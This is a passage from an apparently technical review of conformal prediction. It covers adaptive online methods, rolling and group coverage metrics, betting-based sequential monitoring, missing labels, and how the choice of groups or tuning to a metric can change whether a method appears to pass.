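The metrics so far assume a fixed test set. In online use, cases arrive one at a time and the population can change, as a hospital's mix of patients does in flu season. At each step t, the system sees an input X_t, outputs a prediction set, and then learns the true answer, which it can use to adjust later sets. The usual conformal guarantee often fails in this setting because the cases are not exchangeable, so analysts need to track coverage over time as well as by group.

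### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to correct coverage as data arrive. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value α_t. Its threshold at step t is the (1−α_t) quantile of recent scores, so a lower α_t gives larger sets. After each case, the method updates

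$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,\big(\alpha-(1-Z_t)\big),$$

where Z_t is the coverage indicator and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a hit raises α_t by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

For any stream of data, after T steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-Z_t)-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

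The proof relies on α_t staying between −γ and 1+γ. If α_t falls below 0, the prediction set includes every possible answer, so the next case is a hit and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and α_t falls. Because α_t stays within these bounds, its increases after hits and decreases after misses must nearly cancel in the long run.

If α_1 is also 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 18,100. It needs no assumptions about the data, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream.

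### Two failures that meet the bound

Suppose every tenth case is hard, with a score of 0.9, and the other cases are easy, with scores of 0.2. If ACI starts at α_1 = 0.1 with a calibration window that has the same mix, its threshold is 0.2. It covers nine easy cases, which raises α_t to 0.1045, then misses the hard case, which returns α_t to 0.1. This cycle can repeat forever. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage is 100% for easy cases and zero for hard ones. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* that any group that appears with frequency α is at risk of this.

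A method can also meet the bound without using the data, by returning a set of all possible answers nine times in a row, then an empty set, and repeating. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this cheating in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. If the schedule is unrelated to the type of case, coverage is about 90% in every group, so grouping by feature would not reveal the problem. Grouping by set size or threshold would, because coverage is 100% for the full sets and 0% for the empty ones.

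ACI itself can behave like this. Bastani and colleagues gave it 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, each higher than the last. It ended up outputting the widest possible interval on most steps and occasionally a narrower one that missed. The average width was 1.839, out of a maximum of 2. Intervals just wide enough to contain each answer would have averaged 0.5, and Bastani and colleagues' own method averaged 0.526.

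### Rolling and worst-window coverage

Rolling coverage is the share of hits over the last k steps:

$$\hat c_t(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t}Z_i$$

Gibbs and Candès used a 500-day window to assess prediction sets for the volatility of share prices. They describe the window as the most recent two years, but their formula centres it on day t and so includes 250 later days. A centred window is fine for a retrospective plot, but those later days are not available in live monitoring.

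Gibbs and Candès compared the rolling coverage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with that of a simulated sequence in which each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. ACI's coverage stayed within the variation of that sequence. When they instead fixed the miscoverage level α_t at 0.1, coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 crisis. They examined 12 stocks but plotted only four, which they chose because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the plots don't show how common such failures are.

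To summarise a whole stream, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, take the largest error over all windows of length k:

$$\text{LCE}_k=\max_t\big|\hat c_t(k)-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

They tested this on series from the M4 forecasting competition, with k = 20 and 120 test steps per series. The table compares standard conformal prediction, which uses a quantile of all past errors, with their method, SAOCP. SAOCP combines many copies of an updating rule, each active for a limited period, so it can adapt quickly after a change.

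| Series and forecasting model | Standard: coverage | Standard: LCE | SAOCP: coverage | SAOCP: LCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, LightGBM | 84.4% | 25.2 points | 88.2% | 14.3 points |
| Hourly, ARIMA | 87.1% | 23.7 points | 86.4% | 19.0 points |
| Daily, ARIMA | 89.6% | 29.0 points | 87.5% | 23.8 points |
| Daily, Prophet | 59.9% | 61.4 points | 86.7% | 17.2 points |

In the third row, the standard method's overall coverage is almost exactly 90%, but its worst window is off by 29 points on average. As with SSCV, a value this large can only come from undercoverage.

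LCE is a maximum over overlapping windows, so chance inflates it, as it inflates any worst-group metric. If every step had an independent 90% chance of coverage, coverage in the worst of the 101 windows in each series would still differ from 90% by about 13.5 points on average. SAOCP's LCE of 14.3 points on the hourly LightGBM forecasts is therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

Neither metric detects the two failures described above. In both examples, every ten consecutive steps contain exactly one miss, so rolling coverage over any multiple of ten steps is 90%.

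### Windows for groups

Computing rolling coverage within each group exposes the missed hard cases. The window can contain the group members that arrived in the last k steps, or the last n members, however long ago they arrived.

For a group that makes up 2% of cases, a window of 500 steps holds about 10 members. At 90% coverage, this gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The number of members also varies, typically between 4 and 16. A window of 100 members is much less noisy but spans about 5,000 steps. The table shows how the two windows respond when the group's coverage drops from 90% to 60%.

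| | Last 500 steps | Last 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Group members in the window | about 10 | 100 |
| Standard error at 90% coverage | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Typical time span | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Average reading 1,000 steps after the drop | 60% | 84% |

The time window contains only recent cases, but its reading of 60% has a standard error of 15 points. The membership window is more precise, but 80 of its 100 cases are from before the drop. No window length avoids this trade-off, because a rare group has few recent cases. A useful plot shows both windows, with lengths fixed in advance, and gives the number of members and the time span next to each reading.

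Bharti and colleagues also report the longest run of consecutive misses among each group's members. This detects short, severe failures that averaging over a long window would hide. With 2,500 members and independent 90% coverage, a run of three misses is likely to occur by chance, but a run of six has about a 0.2% chance. The metric is poor at detecting mild failures, because even at 80% coverage the longest run would typically be only four or five.

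### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A monitor checks coverage repeatedly, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an analyst flags any new batch of 100 group members with 16 or more misses. At 90% coverage, each batch has a 4% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%.

Checking a rolling window at every step causes more false alarms than checking separate batches, because it also examines the windows that overlap two batches. Consecutive 100-case windows share 99 cases, so they are far from independent. One unlucky cluster of misses stays in the window for 100 steps and can look like a sustained failure.

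Statisticians call the general problem peeking. *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a 2024 textbook, discusses researchers who stop collecting data as soon as a result is significant. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone who keeps testing in this way is certain to get a false positive eventually. In its simulations, even a more cautious stopping policy had a false-alarm rate more than double the intended one by 10,000 observations.

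A confidence sequence solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited time horizon. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the analyst can check the interval after each case and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

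*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested an approximate version in 1,000 simulated surveys, with a look at the results after every 50 respondents, up to 2,500. For each of the four estimated effects, the 95% sequence missed the true value at one or more looks in fewer than 5% of simulations.

### A betting test for one group

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To test whether a group's coverage is at least 90%, the analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on misses as group members arrive. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 3 after a miss and by 7/9 after a hit. If coverage is exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is

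$$0.1\times 3+0.9\times\tfrac{7}{9}=1,$$

so the bet is fair. If coverage is higher, the analyst loses money on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the monitoring continues. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole stream.

Suppose three in every ten members are misses after a good start:

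| Group members so far | Misses so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 31.4 |

The wealth is above 20 at the 40th member, so the betting test has raised an alarm by then. It needs ten misses at that point, whereas a single exact test planned for 40 members would have needed only eight. The betting test needs more misses because it allows checking after every case.

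These multipliers work best if coverage has fallen to 70%, where the test takes about 20 members on average to reach the alarm level. At 80% it takes about 160, and at 85% the wealth tends to shrink, so the test may never raise an alarm. The analyst can better detect smaller shortfalls by splitting the starting wealth between several bets. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) automates this for binary data, such as coverage indicators, with constant computation per step.

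The analyst obtains a confidence sequence by running a similar game against every possible coverage value and keeping the values against which the wealth has not yet reached 20. The interval shows how low coverage might be, as well as whether it is below 90%.

Groups can share the monitoring system even if their members arrive at different rates, as in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), because each group's wealth changes only when one of its members arrives. With 20 groups, raising the alarm level from 20 to 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. At 70% coverage, this higher level raises the average number of members needed to trigger an alarm from about 20 to 40.

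### Failures that begin later

A long period of good coverage can make the betting test slow to detect a later drop. After 100 members with 90% coverage, the wealth in this example is typically about 0.00001. If coverage then falls to 70%, the alarm takes about 95 more members to trigger, instead of the 20 it would take without the earlier period.

Cumulative averages have the same problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a model's risk as its average loss over all steps so far. If coverage were averaged this way, earlier successes would partly hide a recent drop. For example, if coverage is 90% for 9,000 steps and 60% for the next 1,000, the cumulative average is still 87%.

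Change-detection methods test for failures that start at an unknown time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method detects larger increases in loss sooner, on average. Restarting a betting test regularly speeds up detection, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The analyst would then have to control how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one.

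*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. This matters for coverage because many monitors test for any change in the data. Han and Qu (2026) studied such a monitor on forecasts for five real data streams in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*. Its false-alarm level was 5%, so at most about 7 of 135 runs should have triggered an alarm on exchangeable data. All 135 did, although the streams contained no deliberate errors. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same code triggered an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

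The monitor's assumptions did not hold for the scores it received. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive labels shared 95 of their 96 values, and the forecasting system also kept adapting. When Han and Qu ran the system on synthetic data with no drift, the monitor fired in all 60 runs. The automatic response to the alarms made one brief forecasting error about 12 times larger, even though the alarms did not imply that the forecasts were getting worse. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data with no real change and reporting how often it fires.

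The betting test for coverage allows dependent cases, but it assumes that each new case has at most a 10% chance of a miss, given everything seen so far. Repeated visits by the same patient can break this assumption. If the prediction sets miss every visit by one unusual patient, three of those visits in a row multiply the wealth by 27, even if average coverage across patients is 90%. Counting only one visit per patient would prevent this.

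### Coverage by group and threshold

The alternating full and empty sets have correct coverage in every group, so Bastani and colleagues require more. Their method, MVP (multivalid prediction), divides the possible thresholds into m equal ranges, or buckets, and aims for 90% coverage in every combination of group and bucket. If group g has n_{g,b} members with a threshold q_t in bucket b, the measured coverage is

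$$\hat c_{g,b}=\frac{1}{n_{g,b}}\sum_{t:\,X_t\in g,\;q_t\in b}Z_t.$$

The full and empty sets fall into different buckets, with coverage of 100% and 0%, so this metric detects them. For a fixed number of groups and buckets, MVP's guaranteed error shrinks roughly as 1/√n_{g,b}. Bastani and colleagues note that no method could improve on this rate, since even a perfect one has sampling error of that size.

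They compared MVP with ACI on 5,283 days of share prices for the chipmaker AMD. They defined 20 overlapping groups, where group n contains every day whose number is divisible by n. For each group that a day belonged to, they added random noise to that day's return, so they added noise six times for day 20 but only once for day 23. Group 1 contains every day, so its coverage is the overall coverage.

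MVP's median coverage over 20 trials was close to 90% in every group. ACI was also close to 90% overall, but it undercovered most of the other groups, by 10–20% according to Bastani and colleagues. The smallest group has 264 days, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance cannot explain shortfalls that large. However, the experiment was designed to make some groups harder, so it doesn't show how large the gaps would be on the original prices.

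Another experiment used simulated data with 20 overlapping groups and 20,000 cases. The results are medians over 100 trials. One group, with about half of the cases, had much noisier outcomes. Standard conformal prediction undercovered this group and overcovered its less noisy counterpart. A cautious method, which calibrates each group separately and uses the largest threshold among the groups a case belongs to, overcovered every group except the noisy one. MVP reached the target coverage in all 20 groups with narrower intervals than the cautious method.

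Checking thresholds as well as groups makes the samples much smaller. With 40 buckets, as in most of these experiments, 20 groups produce 800 combinations. If the thresholds in the AMD data were spread evenly, each combination would contain about 24 days on average, giving a standard error of 6 points. But MVP uses some thresholds much more than others, so some combinations would have more data and many would have almost none.

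### Later experiments with small groups

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends ACI to overlapping groups. Its method, GCACI, keeps one adjustable number per group and sets the threshold for each case by adding up the numbers for the groups that case belongs to. After a miss, it raises the numbers for all of that case's groups.

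Ramalingam and colleagues measured convergence by counting the members of each group seen so far, rather than steps of the whole stream. Bastani and colleagues had earlier predicted incomes from US census data for seven groups, omitting four of the nine race codes because they had very little data. Ramalingam's team used all nine, plus two groups for sex and one for everyone. Their stream had 52,794 people, Californians first, then Pennsylvanians. GCACI reached the target faster than MVP, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups.

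They generally found the fastest convergence with a learning rate of 1, but at such a high rate, a single miss may make the next sets include nearly everything. Scores in these experiments lie between 0 and 1, and each miss raises the number for each relevant group by 0.9. Bharti and colleagues report interval length alongside coverage, which would reveal these oversized sets.

Bharti and colleagues tested their own method, POGO, which needs no learning rate, on simulated streams of 50,000 cases. The cases fell into 50 overlapping groups, two of which appeared in 5% of cases and the rest in 25%. Only the rare groups' scores drifted substantially over time. The researchers designed the data so that methods without group adjustments would do badly, and one such method reached at most 70% group coverage. In the version without a sudden shift, POGO and all but one of the GCACI variants came within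 3 points of the target in every group.

In another version, the scores of one rare group jumped a third of the way through the stream. Two GCACI variants with fixed learning rates still had adequate coverage over the whole stream, but they had longer runs of misses than POGO because they recovered slowly, which cumulative group coverage did not show. On real data from intensive care patients and share prices, POGO had slightly shorter intervals than the alternatives but undercovered by 1–2%.

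The guarantees for rare groups are weaker than these results suggest. In an example with 50 groups, scores between 0 and 1, and a 90% coverage level, one group makes up 2% of 50,000 cases. With a learning rate of 1, GCACI's bound on that group's coverage error is about 145 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. POGO's bound is about 8 points. Both bounds apply to average coverage over all 1,000 group members seen so far, so even a small bound would not rule out recent undercoverage.

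For a group that becomes rarer over time, GCACI's bound shrinks to zero only if the number of members grows faster than the square root of T. For POGO's bound, the number only has to grow faster than the logarithm of T. Neither method can guarantee coverage for a group that stops arriving.

### When cases or labels disappear

People in a group can stop using a system because of its errors. Suppose the hard patients in the opening example go elsewhere after a wrong answer, and their share falls from 20% to 5%. Overall coverage rises to 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58% = 96%, even though coverage for the hard patients who remain is still 58%.

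Because 96% is above the target, ACI would shrink the sets until overall coverage returned to 90%, which could lower coverage for the remaining hard patients. The expected number of hard cases in a 500-step window would also fall from 100 to 25. If hard patients stop arriving, a time window will eventually contain none of them, leaving no coverage to calculate, while a membership window will keep showing results from the group's last members. A dashboard should not count either case as a pass.

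Labels can also be missing for cases that do arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies systems that learn the true label only if it is in the prediction set. Coverage measured only on labelled cases will then always be 100%, because every miss is unlabelled. In this setting, the analyst can still calculate coverage by counting each missing label as a miss. That no longer works if labels are also missing for other reasons, such as patients not returning for a follow-up visit.

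Less extreme selection can also be misleading. The invented figures below follow a group whose true coverage stays at about 58%:

| Month | Group members | Labels observed | Hits among labelled cases | Measured coverage | Possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 116 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45–85% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25–100% |

Measured coverage rises from 58% to 100% because fewer members arrive and misses are less likely to receive a label. The last column gives the range from counting all unlabelled cases as misses to counting them all as hits. By the third month, this range is too wide to support any conclusion about the group.

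Late labels have a similar effect. If complicated diagnoses take months to confirm, the most recent labelled cases will be mostly easy ones. Grouping cases by arrival date and waiting for nearly all of their labels avoids this bias but delays the alarm.

Labelling a random sample of cases keeps the coverage estimate unbiased, because the system's decisions don't determine which labels the analyst sees. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a setting where each label becomes available with a fixed probability. Random labelling is slow for rare groups, however. If a group makes up 2% of cases and the analyst labels 10% of all cases, it takes about 50,000 steps to collect 100 labelled members. Sampling rare groups at a higher rate is faster, and each group's estimate stays unbiased as long as the rate within the group doesn't depend on whether the prediction set is likely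 to miss the true label.

Each rolling coverage figure should appear with the group's share of arrivals, the number of members and labels in the window, and the dates they span. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether coverage has improved or the cases the system misses have dropped out of the data.

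## How the choice of groups changes the verdict

Nearly every metric described so far averages the coverage indicator over some group of cases, so the evaluator has to choose the groups. Braun and colleagues call group-based metrics highly sensitive to this choice. An evaluator who wants a particular result can often get it by choosing the groups to suit.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose an analyst splits group g, with n_g test cases, into subgroups A and B. The coverage of the whole group is the weighted average of the two parts:

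$$\hat c_g=\frac{n_A}{n_g}\,\hat c_A+\frac{n_B}{n_g}\,\hat c_B\;\ge\;\min\{\hat c_A,\hat c_B\}$$

The combined group's coverage is an average of A's and B's, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Splitting the group leaves all other groups unchanged, so it cannot raise the worst group's coverage. Merging A and B reverses the split, so it cannot lower that coverage.

Splitting groups cannot lower a metric that takes the largest distance from the nominal level, such as SSCV, because a group's distance is at most the larger of its subgroups' distances. When Jang and Lee split each of their 50 difficulty bins in half, the average worst-bin violation (T-CV) rose for all six methods they tested. The inequality also holds for true coverage, so more test data would not remove the effect.

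An analyst can produce a group with any coverage from zero to the marginal coverage by choosing which cases to put in it. If a test set of 1,000 cases contains 100 misses, a group of all the cases has the marginal coverage, 90%, and a group of only the misses has 0%. A group of the 100 misses and 100 hits has 50% coverage, and a group of the 100 misses and 400 hits has 80%.

Worst-group coverage is meaningless without a rule for forming the groups. To test conditional coverage, the rule must assign a new case to a group before anyone knows whether its prediction set missed the true outcome. This rules out a group made up of the misses, but many other groupings remain possible.

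### One set of predictions, four verdicts

The ImageNet results of Angelopoulos and colleagues show how much the grouping can matter. The table below gives the coverage of RAPS by set size for ResNet-152, with a penalty of λ = 0.1 and a nominal level of 90%. The last column compares the miss rate with the 10% that the nominal level allows.

| Labels in set | Images | Coverage | Misses above or below 10% |
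|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10,476 | 92% | about −210 |
| 2 to 3 | 3,845 | 93% | about −115 |
| 4 to 6 | 4,221 | 89% | about +42 |
| 7 to 10 | 1,436 | 71% | about +273 |
| 11 to 100 | 22 | 59% | about +7 |

Different treatments of the size strata give these values of SSCV:

| Grouping | SSCV | Stratum with the largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Published strata | 31 points | 22 images with 11 to 100 labels |
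| Published strata, ignoring any with under 0.5% of the images | 19 points | 1,436 images with 7 to 10 labels |
| One stratum for 4 to 100 labels | 5.7 points | 5,679 images |
| One stratum for everything | 0 points | all 20,000 images |

All four values are calculated correctly. The 31-point shortfall comes from 13 hits in 22 images, for which the exact 95% interval runs from 36% to 79%. This is good evidence of undercoverage, but it amounts to only about seven extra misses. Most of the extra misses are in the next stratum, where the sets miss the true label for 29% of 1,436 images, with a standard error of just over one point. The merged stratum hides this by averaging those images with 4,221 others that have 89% coverage.

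The grouping also changes how λ = 0.1 compares with other penalties. SSCV is 7 points for both λ = 0 and λ = 1, with or without the merger. λ = 0.1 therefore looks more than four times as bad as either with the published strata, but slightly better than both with the merged stratum.

### Lenient and hostile evaluators

An evaluator can push the other metrics in the same way:

| Choice | To make a method pass | To make it fail |
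|---|---|---|
| Group definitions | Merge hard cases with easy ones | Split until some group fails |
| Minimum group size | Raise it | Lower it |
| Minimum slab size δ | Raise it | Lower it |
| Search directions | Try few | Try thousands on the same cases |
| Embedding | Pick one that scatters the misses | Pick one that clusters them |
| Rolling window | Use a long one | Use a short one |
| Small strata | Drop them | Keep them and omit the counts |

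Most of these effects follow from the arithmetic above. Lowering δ or adding directions gives the worst-slab search more candidates, so the minimum coverage it finds cannot rise. A 200-step window consists of two 100-step windows, so the worst 200-step window cannot have lower coverage than the worst 100-step window. Changing the embedding can raise or lower the result.

Moving the boundaries between groups can change the verdict even if the groups stay the same size. Suppose coverage is 95% for patients aged 50–54 and 65–69, and 80% for those aged 55–64, with equal numbers in each five-year band. Grouping by decade gives 87.5% for both the fifties and the sixties. Ten-year bands that start at 55 give 80% for ages 55–64.

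Lenient choices are hard to spot because each can be justified. Coverage estimates are noisy in small strata and more precise over long windows. But a lenient evaluator uses these arguments only where they improve the result. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the analyst set the minimum group size before or after a small group failed.

An evaluator who wants a method to look bad can search many groups until one shows low coverage by chance. With 1,000 separate groups of 50 cases, all with a true coverage of 90%, there is a 63% chance that at least one group has a measured coverage of 74% or less. A determined search with enough data will also find a group that is truly undercovered, because no useful method covers every input at the nominal rate. The existence of such a group therefore doesn't distinguish a bad method from a good one, but the finding matters if the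 group is large, the shortfall is severe or a miss is especially harmful.

### Optimising for the metric

Developers can also choose the method to suit the groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried six values of λ, from 0.00001 to 0.002, and kept the one with the lowest SSCV on tuning data. They then measured SSCV on separate test images, so the improvement over APS, from 7.0 to 4.1 points for ResNet-152, holds on new images.

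But a low SSCV is no longer independent evidence of even coverage, because λ was chosen to make it low. The same set-size strata were also used for tuning and testing, so unevenness within a stratum went unpenalised. One stratum combines sets of 4 to 6 labels with sets of 7 to 10. At λ = 0.1, its coverage would have been 84%, which conceals the 71% in the table above.

The version of RAPS with a low SSCV is also different from the version with very small sets. With parameters chosen for size, the sets for ResNet-152 averaged only 2.1 labels. At λ = 0.01 they averaged at least 3.6, and tuning for SSCV allowed only lighter penalties, which make the sets larger. The best size and the best SSCV therefore come from different experiments, and together they don't describe any method that was tested.

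Jang and Lee calibrated on the same kind of groups that they later used for scoring. Their methods, O-LAC and O-SAPS, set a separate threshold in each of 10 to 30 difficulty bins. They tuned RAPS and SAPS for low SSCV, as is usual for those methods. Averages over their nine ImageNet networks at the 90% level are as follows:

| Method | Groups used in building it | SSCV | T-CV (50 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
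| LAC | None | 8.2 points | 30.4 points |
| APS | None | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPS | Set size | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| SAPS | Set size | 2.5 | 14.8 |
| O-LAC | Difficulty bins | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| O-SAPS | Difficulty bins | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The methods tuned on set size have the lowest SSCV, and those calibrated on difficulty bins have the lowest T-CV. On ResNet-152, RAPS had the best SSCV of the six methods (2.4 points) but the worst T-CV (27.3 points), so it covered only about 63% of cases in its worst difficulty bin.

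Calibrating by difficulty is a legitimate way to protect hard images. It guarantees coverage within each bin, provided that separate sets of calibration images are used to set the bin edges and the thresholds. If the same images are used for both, Jang and Lee claim only the marginal guarantee. O-LAC and O-SAPS also had a lower average SSCV than LAC and APS, although they were not designed to reduce it, which is some evidence of a wider benefit.

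A low T-CV for these methods mainly confirms that the calibration worked. Chance alone produces a score of about 4 points, so 4.5 is barely above what a method with no real failures across the bins would get. Any remaining failures are within the bins or in groups that cut across them, and finding them requires a different grouping.

Separate thresholds don't always improve the score, even when the metric uses the same kind of bins. When Jang and Lee predicted visual acuity at a 70% level with the network EfficientNet-V2-S, separate thresholds raised T-CV from 13.6 to 17.3 points. They note that their methods tend to give overly wide intervals when bins contain few cases.

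### The Prejudicial Trick

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately bad method, the Prejudicial Trick, that looks good on average coverage and average length. In its example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient "zero to four years". Another, Bob, tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest that they will recover immediately. Both are right 60% of the time, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's four.

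In general, the trick returns a null set with probability 1−p, and otherwise a prediction set calibrated at the higher level (1−α)/p. The null set is empty in classification and a single point in regression. Overall coverage is unchanged:

$$p\times\frac{1-\alpha}{p}+(1-p)\times 0=1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the method returns sets with 94.7% coverage for 95% of cases and nothing useful for the other 5%. The rule from Barber and colleagues in the opening section, which returns either the whole number line or the empty set, is the extreme case p = 1−α.

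The trick shortens the average interval only if the higher level adds little length. If errors are normal and centred on the prediction, it lengthens the average interval, from 3.29 to 3.68 at these settings when the standard deviation is 1. But if the model is always wrong by about 10 units, any useful interval must reach just beyond 10 on both sides of the prediction, so a 94.7% interval is barely longer than a 90% one.

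Min and colleagues created this situation by adding a bias to their models. The trick then shortened the intervals on nine of ten regression datasets. On bicycle rentals, for example, the length fell from 20.5 to 19.6, with 90% coverage both times. This shows a weakness in the usual metrics, but it isn't evidence that published methods exploit it.

Like that rule, the trick can pass any check of coverage by feature, including worst-slab coverage and a trained classifier. The random draw ignores the input, so if the underlying method has exact conditional coverage at every level, the trick preserves that coverage.

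Worst-group coverage can even favour the trick. In 15 comparisons on real data, the trick scored higher than the ordinary method in 12 and lower in one. In one grouping of a health survey, it raised worst-group coverage from 75.5% to 81.8%. The non-null sets must have covered about 86% of that group, since 0.95 × 86.1% = 81.8%. Raising the level therefore added more coverage in this group than the null sets removed.

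Grouping by set size exposes the trick only if empty sets have their own stratum. That stratum has zero coverage, so SSCV is 90 points. Suppose instead that 20,000 images include 1,000 empty sets and 10,000 single-label sets, and that every non-empty set size has 94.7% coverage. If the analyst combines empty and single-label sets, coverage in that stratum is 86% and SSCV is below 5 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these sizes, which treats randomised APS fairly but hides the trick unless the share of empty sets is also published.

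Min and colleagues propose a separate check, interval stability. For each input, the analyst runs the method repeatedly with the same calibration data, calculates the variance of the set's size, and averages over inputs:

$$\text{IS}=E_X\big[\text{Var}\big(|C(X)|\;\big|\;X,\text{calibration data}\big)\big]$$

A higher value means less stability, despite the name. Alice scores zero and Bob scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7. On ImageNet, ordinary RAPS, which is also randomised, scored between 0.01 and 0.20, while the trick scored about 12. The published values for the trick are hard to interpret, because the definition and the reported lengths imply about 20 for the bicycle data, but the paper reports 0.58.

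A value of zero is also easy to obtain. If Bob chose the unlucky patients by the last digits of their record numbers, each patient would get the same answer every time, but the advice would be just as useless. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a value of zero means only that a method passes this check. They also warn that developers could produce a similar effect by retraining a randomised model several times and reporting the run with the shortest intervals. Readers would need to know the number of runs to detect this.

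### Fixing the groups or confirming them

The simplest defence is to write down the groups, the minimum group size and the other settings before seeing any results. The corrections for a fixed list of groups then apply, but the audit can miss failures nobody anticipated, such as the undercoverage of older women in the earlier example.

Even when the analyst fixes the boundaries of set-size strata, the cases in each stratum depend on the method, because set sizes differ between methods. The stratum for 4 to 6 labels, for example, held 4,221 images at λ = 0.1 and 6,051 at λ = 1. A fair comparison between methods also needs at least one grouping in which each case stays in the same group for every method.

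Alternatively, the analyst can search freely for groups in one part of the data and measure their coverage in another, as in the split version of worst-slab coverage. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest fitting a regression tree to the first part, whose leaves define groups that people can understand, and testing those groups on the second part. A hostile evaluator can then no longer exploit groups whose coverage was low only by chance. However, splitting the data reduces statistical power. If a group has 100 test cases and half of them are used for the search, the chance of detecting a fall in coverage to 80% drops from 87% to 56%.

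Checking coverage under several groupings makes a failure harder to hide, but it adds tests, and any correction for multiple testing must count them all. The results may also conflict, as they did for RAPS on ResNet-152. A confirmed failure under one grouping still counts when another grouping passes, because perfect conditional coverage would give 90% coverage in every group defined only by the input.

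### Bounds for groups chosen after the fact

Cherian and Candès also show how to keep all the data and still choose groups after looking at it. The analyst must declare a class of possible groups in advance, such as every age range. The method then gives each group in the class a lower bound on its coverage, and with 95% confidence all the bounds hold at once. It works as follows:

1. Measure the coverage of every group in the class.
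2. Resample the test cases with replacement many times. In each resample, find the largest amount by which any group's coverage exceeds its original value, after rescaling so that tiny groups do not dominate.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest amounts, t*.
4. Subtract a margin based on t* from each group's measured coverage.

With the settings used in their main example, a group that makes up a share w of the test cases, where w is at least 1%, gets the bound

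$$\hat c_G-\frac{t^*\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the coverage indicator over all cases. A group a quarter as large has twice the margin. Below 1%, the margin grows with 1/w², so a group a quarter as large has 16 times the margin and the bound soon becomes useless.

A test on simulated data used 4,000 cases with one feature between 0 and 5, and all 1,275 ranges of that feature with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and no range of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%. The 95% confidence still applies if a reader picks out one of these ranges, for any reason.

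Bounds that must all hold at once are loose. With 400 cases and 90% confidence, one range with a true coverage of 89.5% had a lower bound of only 80.1%. With 1,600 cases, Cherian and Candès could certify 5.5% of the eligible ranges as having coverage above 90%. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples. In their simulations, bounds with a nominal confidence of 90% all held in 81.5% of trials with 100 cases and in 91% with 1,600.

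The declared class of groups cannot be too flexible. Cherian and Candès require it to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways the class can divide up a sample. Ranges, rectangles and half-spaces qualify, but the class of all subsets does not, because it would always contain the group made up of the misses. The guarantee also fails if the analyst looks at the data before declaring the class.

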